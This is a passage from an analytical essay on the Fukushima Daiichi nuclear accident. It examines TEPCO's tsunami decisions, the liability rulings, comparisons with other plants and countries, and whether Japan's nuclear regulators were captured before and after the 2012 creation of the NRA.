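Okuyama describes how little access the engineers had to decision-makers. They seem to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to senior people in the smoking room. In an email of 1 July 2009, he warned Kaneto about presenting a proposal before enough departments had privately agreed to it. Reactor specialists held most of the important posts, and civil engineers had much less influence.

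*Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast* (Okuyama, 2024) uses the court records and other investigative material to compare what TEPCO's employees and executives thought in 2008 and 2009. Concern about a tsunami and support for the long-term evaluation fell as rank rose, and the most junior employee was the most worried. Okuyama attributes this pattern to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a fact conflicts with what they have committed themselves to, and to several biases, such as a preference for the status quo and a tendency to avoid subjects outside one's expertise.

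The pattern fits the emails and testimony, but its cause is harder to establish. The junior people in this dispute were also the tsunami specialists, so the difference the study found may reflect knowledge as much as rank. The study also covers only people whom investigators had reason to question, and much of the evidence about their opinions comes from statements they made after the disaster.

In February 2017, TEPCO argued in the shareholders' lawsuit against its former directors that its tsunami measures had been appropriate given the knowledge of the time. That makes its task force's 2012 admission that the company could have prevented the accident weaker than it looked.

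### Six rulings

Courts have considered much the same history in three kinds of case. Evacuees sued the state and TEPCO, shareholders sued the directors, and three executives stood trial for professional negligence resulting in death and injury.

| Date | Court | Whose liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Sendai High Court | The state | Liable |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | The state | Not liable |
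| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Former TEPCO executives | Four must pay 13.32 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Two former executives (criminal) | Acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | The four executives | Not liable |
| January 2026 | Supreme Court | The state | Evacuees' appeals dismissed in nine cases |

The shareholders won first. According to Fortune (2022), 48 of them argued that the company could have prevented the meltdowns, and Judge Asakura Yoshihide agreed that its leaders had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. JURIST's *Japan court rules TEPCO executives liable for Fukushima meltdown* (2022) reports that the judges thought the executives had ignored warnings based on scientific data. The court cleared one executive and held four liable: Katsumata Tsunehisa, the former chairman; Shimizu Masataka, the former president; and two former vice-presidents,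 Takekuro Ichiro and Muto. The damages of about 97 billion dollars were to go to TEPCO, since shareholders in such a suit claim on the company's behalf.

On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court reversed the District Court's compensation ruling. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the judges, under Kino Toshikazu, found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. The shareholders have appealed. US-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* supports the District Court's ruling but describes the outcome at the Supreme Court as uncertain.

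In the criminal case, the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, six months after the shareholders' victory. The two rulings did not strictly contradict each other, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than an award of damages, though The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* described them as at odds. *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, records that the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on 5 March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous October, which ended the case against him.

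These rulings depended largely on whether the long-term evaluation was good enough to require a director to act. The testimony establishes that TEPCO had a figure of 15.7 metres, that its specialists wanted to act on it, and that Muto chose not to do so yet, but it cannot settle whether the evaluation was good enough. The District Court and the High Court disagreed about what a responsible person should have concluded from the figure.

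TEPCO had to compensate the evacuees whether or not it had been negligent, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator strictly liable. An award against the company therefore doesn't show whether it was negligent. To win against the state, the evacuees had to show that the economy minister had wrongly failed to use his powers, and that using them would have prevented the accident. The 2022 judgment rejected their claim on the second point. Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in nine more group suits, in which high courts had already cleared the state.

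### Would an order have stopped the water?

If a plant failed to meet the technical standards, the minister could order the utility to repair it, alter it or stop using it. Three of the four Supreme Court judges considered what would have happened if he had given TEPCO such an order based on the long-term evaluation. They accepted that the 15.7-metre calculation was reasonable and had a margin of safety. They concluded that TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for that tsunami, because Japanese plants were normally protected by keeping water off the site.

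But the real tsunami was much larger and came from more directions:

| | Estimated in 2008 | March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude of the earthquake | About 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Greatest depth of water near the main buildings | About 2.6 m | About 5.5 m |
| Where the water came onto the site of Units 1 to 4 | South-east | South-east and east |

A wall built for the estimate would have mainly protected the south-east. The majority concluded that a great deal of water would probably still have come in and knocked out the emergency power, so the evacuees had not shown that an order would have prevented the accident. The majority did not decide whether the minister had been wrong to do nothing. Justice Kanno Hiroyuki, who agreed with the result, wrote that it was hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been far too slow.

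Justice Kusano Koichi, also in the majority, considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the panel predicted. He examined the plant unit by unit and found that the emergency generators, apart from one at Unit 6, would probably have failed. But the weaker shaking would have left the grid connection intact, so the reactors would probably have kept their cooling even without a seawall. On his reasoning, the predicted tsunami did not make an order necessary, and an order would not have helped against the real one.

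Kusano admitted that his result depended partly on luck. On the day of the earthquake, Unit 3 happened to be drawing its outside power through Unit 2 because of construction work, and Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. He was "filled with horror" at this, and thought it could be a strong reason to find that the state had neglected its duty. He also considered only two sizes of tsunami. A regulator in 2003 or 2008 had to protect the plant against a range of sizes, including waves somewhat larger than the estimate, which a wall with a reasonable margin might have stopped.

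Justice Miura Mamoru dissented, and his account of the engineering is more persuasive. A seawall takes years to build, and until it was finished the plant would have run with its emergency power equipment on the ground floor or in the basement of buildings that TEPCO now expected to flood. Any serious response to an order would have included making those rooms watertight, which is much quicker. He thought the minister should have given the order by about July 2003, leaving more than seven years for the work.

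He also thought that the watertight rooms would probably have kept the water out. The real flood was deeper than the estimate near most of the buildings, but the calculation had shown water almost 5 metres deep beside one building that housed emergency generators. The tsunami came in through doors, vents and other openings, and did no significant damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings. He disputed the assumption that the wall would have faced only south-east, because the same calculation showed waves of around 10 metres inside the harbour. He thought a designer should not have trusted the model to within a few centimetres.

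Kanno replied that no expert seems to have seriously argued for such measures before the accident, and that it would be unfair to judge officials by a standard that arose from it. The principle is fair, but he overstated the facts. In 2006 NISA and its technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, held a study group on flooding, which TEPCO and FEPC attended as observers. TEPCO told the group that water a metre above the ground at Unit 5 could enter through the doors and disable the power equipment.

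In April 2007, according to the Science Council's subcommittee, the support body analysed a 1999 flood that had filled basements at the French plant of Le Blayais. It calculated that a similar flood at a Fukushima-type reactor could carry a risk of core damage as high as 1 in 29, and recommended watertight doors. The subcommittee was otherwise fairly lenient towards TEPCO and doubted that defences built for the estimate would have kept the site dry, but it concluded that both the company and NISA had neglected to prepare for a flooded site despite knowing the danger.

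The judges also gave little attention to stopping the reactors. Kanno mentioned it as one possible response while TEPCO built the wall, and Miura thought officials should have considered it. If the minister had ordered a shutdown in 2009 and TEPCO had still been building the wall in March 2011, the fuel would have been much cooler and the operators would have had far more time. An order in 2003, followed by an inadequate wall and a restart, might have ended in the same accident. Whether regulation could have prevented the disaster therefore depends on what the regulator demanded and when, and the majority considered only a demand for a wall.

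### Capture when the wall would have failed

Even if the majority was right, NISA might still have been captured. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture concerns a shift in policy, which can happen without causing a disaster. But the majority's conclusion counts against the Diet commission's stronger claim that collusion caused this accident. That claim then depends on whether an independent regulator would have asked for more than a wall.

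The judgment is also hard to use as evidence against capture, because the majority inferred what TEPCO would have done from what Japanese plants normally did before the accident. If the utilities had helped to keep those norms undemanding, the court was measuring the effect of regulation by a standard that the industry had influenced. Miura made a similar objection without alleging capture, writing that neglect by officials and the company should not become a reason to excuse them from better measures. A court has good reasons to judge people by the practice of their time, but a historian studying capture also needs to ask how that practice came about.

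The July 2008 meeting is itself weak evidence of capture, because the regulator, NISA, had no part in it. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. Withholding it fits Suzuki's description of an operator exploiting what it knows, but NISA's officials could hardly have been lenient with TEPCO over a calculation they had never seen.

They could have asked for one much earlier. Miura describes an exchange in August 2002, soon after the long-term evaluation appeared, in which NISA asked TEPCO to explain whether Fukushima Daiichi was safe. TEPCO answered that no tsunami earthquake had ever happened off Fukushima and that they occurred only in special places. NISA told the company to find out why the earthquake panel thought otherwise. TEPCO consulted one member of the subcommittee that had drafted the evaluation, and reported that he had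 objected to the conclusion but that his colleagues had decided such earthquakes could happen anywhere. TEPCO added that the civil engineers' method included no such earthquake off Fukushima and that it would deal with the matter through probabilistic studies, and NISA accepted this.

Officials raised the right question and dropped it after the company replied, as one would expect if the regulator had been captured. TEPCO even cited the method its own industry had helped to write. But TEPCO did not hide the panel's conclusion, and many seismologists shared the company's doubts. NISA may simply have been unable to judge the science.

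The regulator may also have misunderstood its powers. The state argued in court that the minister could not use an order of this kind to correct a plant's basic design, and Miura thought the state had been misreading the law since before the accident. If officials believed they couldn't order a change, they had a reason not to pursue the question, whatever the utilities wanted.

The academics acted better here than the Diet commission's general criticism would suggest. The panel published a warning that the industry disliked, and the expert whom TEPCO consulted in February 2008 told it to take the warning seriously. TEPCO had a respectable reason to wait without any of them saying the estimate was wrong, because the civil engineers' society could spend several years studying the question.

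## Comparisons with other plants and countries

Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre on 11 March 2011, about 60 kilometres nearer than Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami was roughly the same height at both plants, but Onagawa's three reactors shut down with their cores undamaged. NISA regulated both plants, so capture of NISA cannot by itself explain why only Fukushima Daiichi melted down. Capture may also explain less about Japan than the Diet commission thought if countries with more independent regulators left their plants exposed to floods too.

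### Onagawa

Tohoku Electric began planning Onagawa, its first nuclear plant, in the late 1960s. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), written by two of the company's managers, describes how it chose the height of the site. Staff searched historical documents, questioned people at a nearby beach and estimated a tsunami height of about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's first figure. The company had separately concluded that ground at around 15 metres would suit the plant best, and it asked nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields whether that would be safe.

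Honma Masashi, an emeritus professor at Tokyo University, chaired this committee, which met between 1968 and 1980. The experts warned that an earthquake further south than those of 1896 and 1933, like the Jogan earthquake of 869 or another in 1611, might cause a higher tsunami. They advised that high ground was an effective defence and that 15 metres was enough, and Tohoku Electric built at 14.8 metres.

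These academics sat on a utility's committee and still gave cautious advice. They took the Jogan tsunami seriously about thirty years before TEPCO told a government working group that the tsunami was a topic for research. But their advice supported what the company already preferred, so it doesn't show how they would have advised a company that wanted to build on low ground.

The Mainichi Daily News' *Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (2012) credits one executive, Hirai Yanosuke. It reports that he was apparently alone in pushing for a height of 14.8 metres, while colleagues thought 12 metres was enough and derided his proposal as excessive. Both accounts may be true, since Hirai could have won the argument inside the company before the experts endorsed the result. Neither account mentions a regulator asking for the extra height.

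The company's estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987, from a simulation of the 1611 tsunami, and to 13.6 metres in 2002. The 2002 figure seems to have stayed internal, because The Japan Times' *Onagawa plant safety inadequate* (2011) gives 9.1 metres as the highest tsunami the plant anticipated. The tide gauge recorded about 13 metres in March 2011. The earthquake had lowered the site by about a metre, which left it roughly 80 centimetres above the tsunami. If the plant had been built on ground at 12 metres, it would have stood in about 2 metres of water.

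Meshkati and Ryu (2014) argue in *Onagawa* that the plant survived because of Tohoku Electric's safety culture, since most other factors were similar at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had been less careful there. According to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015), it cut the site's natural bluff from about 30 metres to 10 to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater, and to set the reactors nearer bedrock.

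But great tsunamis had struck the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, within living memory when the company was planning the plant, while TEPCO knew of nothing comparable off Fukushima. Onagawa was also lucky, since the earthquake cut all but one of its five outside power lines and water entered the basement of one reactor building through a seawater channel.

### Tokai Daini

Tokai Daini, a plant owned by Japan Atomic Power, is about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that the company raised its design tsunami from 4.9 to 5.7 metres, using an Ibaraki Prefecture model based on an earthquake like the one off Boso in 1677. The company then built a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps and finished it on 9 March 2011. Two days later the water there reached 5.4 metres. The plant lost all its outside power and one of its three emergency generators, but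 the other two kept the cooling running.

Kaido Yuichi, a lawyer for the group that supported the prosecution of TEPCO's executives, said in a January 2019 talk that these measures took account of the government's long-term evaluation. He had an interest in drawing a contrast with TEPCO, but his account fits the other account, because the 1677 earthquake was one of the three the evaluation counted.

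Tokai Daini is a better test of NISA's influence than Onagawa. Tohoku Electric chose Onagawa's site decades before NISA existed, whereas Japan Atomic Power was improving Tokai Daini's defences under the same regulator, and with much the same science, as TEPCO when it postponed its own improvements in July 2008. Japan Atomic Power seems to have acted in response to a prefecture's model. However, that model raised the estimated tsunami height by less than a metre, while TEPCO faced an estimate 5.7 metres above the ground that Units 1 to 4 stood on. A company willing to pay for a small wall might still have balked at a large one.

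### Company decisions and the regulator

The earthquake affected two more reactor sites on the same stretch of coast, both TEPCO's. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give these figures:

| Plant | Highest estimate adopted before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 | Ground level | Outside power lines lost | Generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10–13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
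| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Fukushima Daini complicates the idea that company culture explains the Fukushima Daiichi accident. TEPCO ran both plants and had underestimated the tsunami at both, but at Daini the wave was lower, one power line survived, and the operators improvised well enough to save all four reactors.

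The companies' decisions still explain most of the difference between Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi, but they don't explain why nobody made TEPCO do better. The purpose of a regulator is to bring careless companies up to the standard of careful ones. Both companies used the civil engineers' method in 2002, but Tohoku Electric applied it to earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 along the trench, and TEPCO to earthquakes of about 7.5. Synolakis and Kânoğlu call it inconceivable to any experienced scientist or civil engineer that plants so close together had different design earthquakes. A regulator who compared the two studies would at least have asked why they differed.

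NISA also failed to control companies other than TEPCO. According to Brookings, four nuclear companies admitted in 2002 to concealing cracks, and seven of twelve utilities admitted in 2007 to falsifying safety records. The comparison within Japan therefore counts against capture as the sole cause of the accident, but it is what one would expect if the regulator, whether captured or simply weak, let each utility set its own standard.

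### Eighty-nine plants by the water

Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*, compared 89 coastal plants around the world. They began with the Japanese plants that the tsunami hit and identified three things that had mattered early in the crisis: the height of the plant, the height of its seawall, and the position of its backup generators and whether these were waterproof. They then collected the same information for every plant, along with the run-up heights of past waves nearby. (Run-up is the highest point on land that a wave reaches.)

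Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, though protection varied widely inside and outside Japan. Older plants and those owned by the largest utilities appeared especially exposed. Writing in the *Washington Post* about the same 89 plants, Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2012) named these utilities as TEPCO, Kansai Electric and Chubu Electric, and said that Fukushima Daiichi was not the most vulnerable plant in Japan.

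The finding about large utilities fits the idea that the most powerful companies got the most lenient treatment, but it could partly reflect the age of their plants. The big utilities were among the first to build reactors, when engineers knew less about tsunamis, and a plant cannot be moved uphill once built. Comparing large and small utilities' plants of the same age would separate the two explanations.

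The United States had the second-highest number of inadequately protected plants, after Japan. It also had more reactors than any other country, so its high count does not mean that a typical American plant was badly protected. But the study probably understated the American risk, because written records of great waves go back only about 350 years in the United States, compared with about 2,000 in East Asia, and a longer record will usually contain a larger wave. Run-up is also a rough measure, because the height a wave reaches on a hillside can differ greatly from the depth of water at a plant.

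Japan's poor ranking is therefore evidence that something was wrong with its regulation, though the ranking doesn't show whether capture was the cause. The American result suggests that an independent regulator does not guarantee that a plant is protected from flooding. But Lipscy and colleagues note that American plants generally had watertight backup power after September 2001, which was an important advantage.

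### NISA and the American regulator

The NRC, the US regulator, was independent and had no duty to promote nuclear power, while NISA was part of METI, the ministry responsible for promoting it. NISA's officials could therefore return from regulating reactors to promoting them, an option NRC engineers did not have. They could still leave for industry jobs, and Brookings mentions an NRC commissioner who voted on a matter that benefited companies with which he was negotiating employment.

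Brookings found that neither the NRC nor NISA was short of resources. Comparing their staff numbers would show little, because the NRC had 104 reactors to oversee and did more of the technical work itself. It reviewed risks plant by plant with newer methods, whereas NISA largely left risk assessment to the operators. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a later study in which a senior NISA official confirmed that the agency, which was responsible for checking calculations of tsunami run-up at Fukushima Daiichi, had "neither 'commissioned nor reviewed'" them.

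The industry's formal role differed less between Japan and the United States than one might expect. In 2005 nuclear companies supplied 11 of the 19 members of a Japanese panel revising safety standards. In the United States, the NRC got 90 per cent of its money from industry fees, and in a 2002 survey nearly half its employees said they feared that raising safety concerns could hurt their careers. The American nuclear industry spent nearly 54 million dollars in a year lobbying Congress. The NRC's inspector general found 24 cases in which plants had failed to report defects, and the agency had fined nobody for such failures in eight years.

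Ikeda, in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, argues that lobbying is much more intense in the United States than in Japan, and that US power companies file many lawsuits against the NRC. He gives no figures, but if he is even roughly right, the amount of lobbying can't explain why the NRC imposed a blackout rule in 1988 and NISA's predecessors did not. It seems more likely that similar pressure had less effect on the NRC, though perhaps still some, because the agency could check a company's calculations and wasn't responsible for promoting nuclear power.

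### Rival explanations

NISA's shortage of staff expertise helps to explain why it didn't notice the problem with the tsunami calculations unaided, but not why it failed to seek help after TEPCO's evasive answer in August 2002. The agency didn't review the calculations, which suggests that it couldn't judge them, and the private inquiry found that the utilities had far more technical knowledge. Japan, however, had some of the world's leading tsunami engineers. In November 2010 TEPCO presented its 5.7-metre estimate for Fukushima Daiichi at a symposium sponsored by NISA's own technical support body. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the session's chairman had helped to write the published account of the civil engineers' method. NISA could have asked such experts for an independent review.

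METI promoted nuclear power and also regulated it through NISA. It wanted more reactors at home and exports abroad, and a finding that an old plant was unsafe would have hurt both. Its officials also had a personal interest. Brookings mentions a METI director-general who later took a job at TEPCO. Yet the NSC, which sat outside METI, was just as lenient over blackouts, so moving NISA to another ministry might not have been enough. And if METI's own wishes had settled every question, FEPC would have had little reason to lobby committee members and secretariats so hard.

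**Local politics and fear of lawsuits.** The NSC worried that stricter rules would alarm residents, and TEPCO later admitted that it had feared the legal consequences of improving its plants. American experience suggests that such fears need not weaken safety. In the 1970s, court challenges by opponents made permits slow and costly, and US companies planned no new plants for almost three decades. But Synolakis and Kânoğlu also trace the rise of probabilistic earthquake assessment to concern in those years over planned plants in California. In Japan, local government helped raise a standard at Tokai Daini. Fear of opponents probably did slow Japanese regulators, because they had already promised perfect safety.

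The pattern among the 89 plants fits the idea that TEPCO's size brought it leniency. But when it emerged in 2002 that TEPCO had falsified maintenance records, the chief executive and four other senior executives resigned and the company had to take 17 reactors offline. This shows that TEPCO did not control its ministry, and that the authorities could hurt the company when they had a scandal to act on. They were much less willing to do so over the risk of a tsunami.

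Ordinary misjudgement also led people under no pressure from a utility to underestimate tsunamis. In 1993, an 11-metre tsunami overtopped parts of the 4.5-metre seawall that protected towns on the island of Okushiri. The breakwater at the port of Kamaishi, the deepest in the world, cost nearly 1.5 billion dollars and largely crumpled in the 2011 tsunami. A 2008 US NRC assessment described Japan's methods for judging tsunami hazards as among the most advanced in the world.

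Japan was not the only country to design nuclear plants for disasters that were too small. Lyman (2011), in *Surviving the one-two nuclear punch*, wrote that many American plants appeared to face greater risks than they were designed for, particularly from earthquakes. A commentary from the Rising Powers Initiative expresses doubt that Japan's negligence was unusual compared with other countries', and describes the evidence about the site before the accident as inconclusive. The way engineers think may be part of the problem. Meshkati, who advised an American scientific panel on the accident, told reporters that planning for something that might happen once in 1,000 years was not really part of engineers' training or nature (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Fukushima Study Emphasizes Unthinkable US Nuclear Disasters*).

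I find this the most serious rival for the decades before 2002.

It is much weaker for the years that followed, when TEPCO had an estimate of 15.7 metres and engineers who wanted to act on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged that the accident could have been prevented if TEPCO and NISA had followed international best practice. Madarame, the NSC's chairman, said much the same of the regulators, who by his account knew of the standards they were failing to meet. Kingston quotes him in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* as saying that while global standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" for not meeting them.

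### The dispute over liberalisation

The economy ministry and the utilities fought for years over the electricity market, though all these explanations treat them as fairly stable allies. From the late 1990s, reformers in the ministry wanted to expose the regional monopolies to competition and separate their transmission lines from their power stations. The utilities, led by TEPCO, replied that competition would endanger the electricity supply and make reactors hard to finance.

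Neither side won outright. Large customers could choose their electricity supplier from 2000, and smaller businesses followed, but households had to wait until 2016. The government did not require the utilities to separate their transmission businesses until 2020.

The dispute is good evidence that the village was less united than its name suggests, since some officials wanted to break up TEPCO's monopoly. It is weaker evidence against capture of the safety regulator, because an industry can lose ground on prices and still get its way on seawalls. Competition and safety may even have been connected. The government relied on private companies to build the reactors its energy policy required, which gave the utilities bargaining power, and the prospect of competition gave them another reason to avoid expensive work on old plants.

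The utilities were also divided on safety, as Onagawa and Tokai Daini show. FEPC could present a common position on a draft rule, but it did not decide how high each company built.

### Which explanations compete with capture

One way to sort the explanations is to ask whether the rules would have been just as weak if the utilities had never lobbied anyone. They would have been if the cause was ordinary misjudgement, or a ministry that went easy on reactors because it wanted more of them, so both are real alternatives to regulatory capture. The regulators' fear of alarming residents is another, to the extent that it came from their own earlier promises.

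A utility's dominance is a possible means of capture rather than a rival explanation, because it matters only if the utility uses it. The shortage of experts could be either, depending on whether a company exploited it. Fear of lawsuits is a means of capture if the utilities pressed it on the regulators, but a rival explanation if the regulators felt it themselves.

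## Regulation after 2012 as a test of the diagnosis

If the failures before 2011 came from the way Japan organised its regulation, a regulator organised differently should behave differently. Japan has had a rough test of this since September 2012, when the NRA replaced NISA and the NSC. Most of the NRA's first officials came from NISA, so the change was more in the rules they worked under than in the staff.

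Regulation after 2012 is still a rough test of the diagnosis, because the accident also changed public opinion and weakened the utilities. Any regulator would probably have been strict a year after three meltdowns. Recent decisions, made while the government wants reactors restarted, are a better test of the regulatory structure than the early ones.

### The design of the NRA

Five commissioners run the NRA. The prime minister appoints them with the Diet's consent, and the agency is attached to the Environment Ministry, which is not responsible for promoting nuclear power. The first five included Shimazaki, the seismologist whose warning TEPCO had put off acting on, and Ōshima Kenzō, a former ambassador who had served on the Diet commission.

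The no-return rule, part of the law that created the NRA, bars staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power or taking jobs in the nuclear industry. The government's bill had covered only senior officials. According to an *Akahata* editorial of July 2026, the Communists, the LDP and Komeito, all then in opposition, insisted on covering all staff, and the governing Democratic Party gave way.

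The Diet also gave the NRA power to apply new standards to old plants. Under its backcheck, NISA had let owners keep their reactors running while they studied them, but from July 2013 a reactor could not restart unless it met the new standards. In 2014 the NRA absorbed NISA's technical support body, which gave it more engineers of its own.

The NRA's first chairman, Tanaka Shunichi, insisted on holding all discussions with utilities in public. He told the ten-year review that operators in an open meeting "couldn't say anything peculiar". The NRA also publishes its experts' declarations of industry money, though a donation to a laboratory doesn't disqualify anyone.

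### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. A permanent Diet committee with expert advisers | Largely carried out: the lower house formed a special committee in 2013 and gave it advisers in 2017 |
| 2. Reform of crisis management | Partly: new emergency rules, and evacuation plans out to about 30 km |
| 3. Health care, monitoring and information for residents | Partly: state money for Fukushima Prefecture's health survey |
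| 4. Rules for dealings with utilities, and a monitoring body appointed by the Diet | Partly: public meetings and records, but no monitoring body |
| 5. An independent regulator | Largely carried out: the NRA |
| 6. New nuclear laws, applied to old reactors | Largely carried out in 2012 and 2013 |
| 7. Independent commissions on open questions | Not carried out |

The Diet did better at reorganising the government than at taking on work itself. It was responsible for setting up the committee, the monitoring body and the commissions, but it created only the committee.

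The commission had also wanted the utilities to stop negotiating with regulators through FEPC. In 2018 the industry set up the Atomic Energy Association to discuss technical questions with the NRA. These discussions are public, which is an improvement on FEPC's dealings with NISA, but the companies still agree on a common position beforehand.

### Stricter rules and a refusal

The 2013 standards replaced the old 30-minute blackout rule with a requirement for batteries that last 24 hours, along with mobile generators and other backup power. Utilities must plan for a tsunami higher than any on record at the site, and keep water out of rooms that hold essential equipment. Justice Miura thought a competent order would have led to such protection at Fukushima Daiichi.

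In November 2024 the NRA refused to let Japan Atomic Power restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor in Fukui Prefecture. It was the first refusal under the new standards, which forbid placing important reactor buildings on top of an active fault. The company could not rule out that a fault near the reactor was active and ran beneath it. Its staff had also rewritten descriptions of rock samples, and the NRA had twice suspended the review.

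The NRA used the definition of an active fault that FEPC had tried to soften before 2006. At Tsuruga it also counted uncertainty against the operator, Japan Atomic Power, whereas in 2002 NISA had let TEPCO carry on even though nobody could rule out a great earthquake off Fukushima. This is the clearest sign that the new regulator behaves differently, but Japan Atomic Power is small, and turning down its reactor was easier than turning down a large utility's.

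The NRA was not lenient with TEPCO either. In 2021 it in effect banned the company from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of security failures at the plant, and it lifted the ban only in December 2023. Unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026. It was TEPCO's first reactor to restart since the accident and the fifteenth in Japan. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) describes a seawall 15 metres above sea level and several backup power sources. TEPCO had delayed the restart by a day after a wrong setting kept an alarm from sounding.

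The slow pace of restarts, fifteen in fifteen years, is weaker evidence of the regulator's independence than it looks. Courts and governors held up several reactors, and some reviews were slow because companies submitted poor work.

The NRA has also kept to its standards when energy was short. In April 2026, when the war in Iran had almost halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a member of the Diet asked whether Japan could speed up reactor restarts. The economy minister ruled out special legislation. The NRA's chairman, Yamanaka Shinsuke, replied that the standards made no distinction between peacetime and emergencies, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026).

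### The deadline that moved

The 2013 standards also require a separate facility from which operators can cool a reactor remotely if, for example, terrorists fly an aircraft into the plant. This requirement addresses much the same danger as the American order that NISA had kept to itself. Utilities had five years to build the facility after the NRA approved a plant's construction plan.

In 2019 the utilities asked for more time to build anti-terrorism facilities, and the NRA refused. Reactors at Sendai and Mihama later shut down because their facilities weren't ready. In February 2026 the NRA decided to reconsider the deadline. By then 11 of 12 reactors had missed it, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). On 1 April the commissioners agreed to count the five-year deadline from the start of commercial operation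 instead (Jiji Press, 2026).

Aliyeva reports in *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities* that the NRA approved the change by August. Onagawa 2 would otherwise have faced a shutdown in December 2026. The deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was expected to move from September 2029 to April 2031.

*Akahata* calls this deference to the power companies. The case for capture is fairly good by Carpenter and Moss's test. The policy shifted in the industry's favour, and the industry had asked for this. The public is worse off, because reactors will run for longer without a protection that the NRA itself considers necessary.

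Yamanaka denied that this was deregulation and said that a regulator should not enforce rules nobody can keep. Some evidence supports him, since nearly all the utilities failed to finish on time even though a shutdown is very expensive for them. But this is an argument for a longer construction period, which need not depend on when a reactor starts selling electricity.

The requirement is still enforced. In November 2026 TEPCO said that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 7 would start more than a year late because its facility was behind schedule (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026).

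The change matters for the diagnosis because the NRA had the same structure when it refused in 2019 as when it agreed in 2026. More deadlines had been missed by then, but government policy had also changed. *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* notes that the energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and called for making the most of existing plants. A commission outside METI may resist a utility better than NISA did but still struggle to resist a change in national policy.

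### Contacts with METI and the split vote

The limit on reactors' age raises the same question. After the accident, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. In 2022 the government wanted to exclude from this count the years reactors had spent shut down for safety reviews or under court orders, so that some could run for more than 60 years after first starting up.

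Officials of the NRA's secretariat discussed the change informally with METI officials before the commissioners took it up in public. A leaked document revealed the contacts that December. Earlier regulators' secretariats had also settled matters with outsiders before the experts met, though in this case the outsiders came from a ministry. The NRA's promise of openness was supposed to end that habit.

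On 13 February 2023 the commissioners, who normally decided by consensus, approved the new system by four votes to one. Ishiwatari Akira, a geologist, voted against it, saying that no new scientific or technical knowledge required the change and that it did not make reactors safer. Sugiyama Tomoyuki voted in favour but complained that they had rushed the discussion to meet a deadline set by others.

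The majority had a reasonable defence. In 2020, two years before METI's push, the NRA had already said that how long Japan uses its reactors is a policy question, and that its own job is to judge whether an old reactor is safe. The new system also requires a safety review after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. But the law of May 2023 moved the limit on operating life from the NRA's legislation to the electricity law, which METI administers. The NRA can still stop an old reactor if it finds something wrong, but it no longer enforces a fixed limit that would apply even if its inspectors missed a problem.

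The episode is weak evidence of capture by the industry, because the only documented pressure came from METI. It is stronger evidence about the regulator's independence, since the main point of the reform was to separate the regulator from METI.

### A new safety myth?

Suzuki makes almost the opposite complaint. He thinks the NRA took independence so far that it became isolated, and he borrows a comparison from Shiina Tsuyoshi, who worked for the Diet commission's secretariat. In Shiina's view, the NRA sets "homework", the utility completes it, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. He thinks American regulators instead set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company decide how to meet it.

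Under "homework" regulation, the regulator has to think of every danger in advance, and a utility has little reason to look for others. Operators' executives told the review that once a plant met a requirement, neither the companies nor the NRA saw a need to do more. Suzuki concludes that Japan has created a "new 'safety myth'", in which people again take comfort in believing that somebody has thought of everything. He makes the same point about evacuation, where local governments write a manual and pass, but may be no better prepared for an emergency it doesn't cover.

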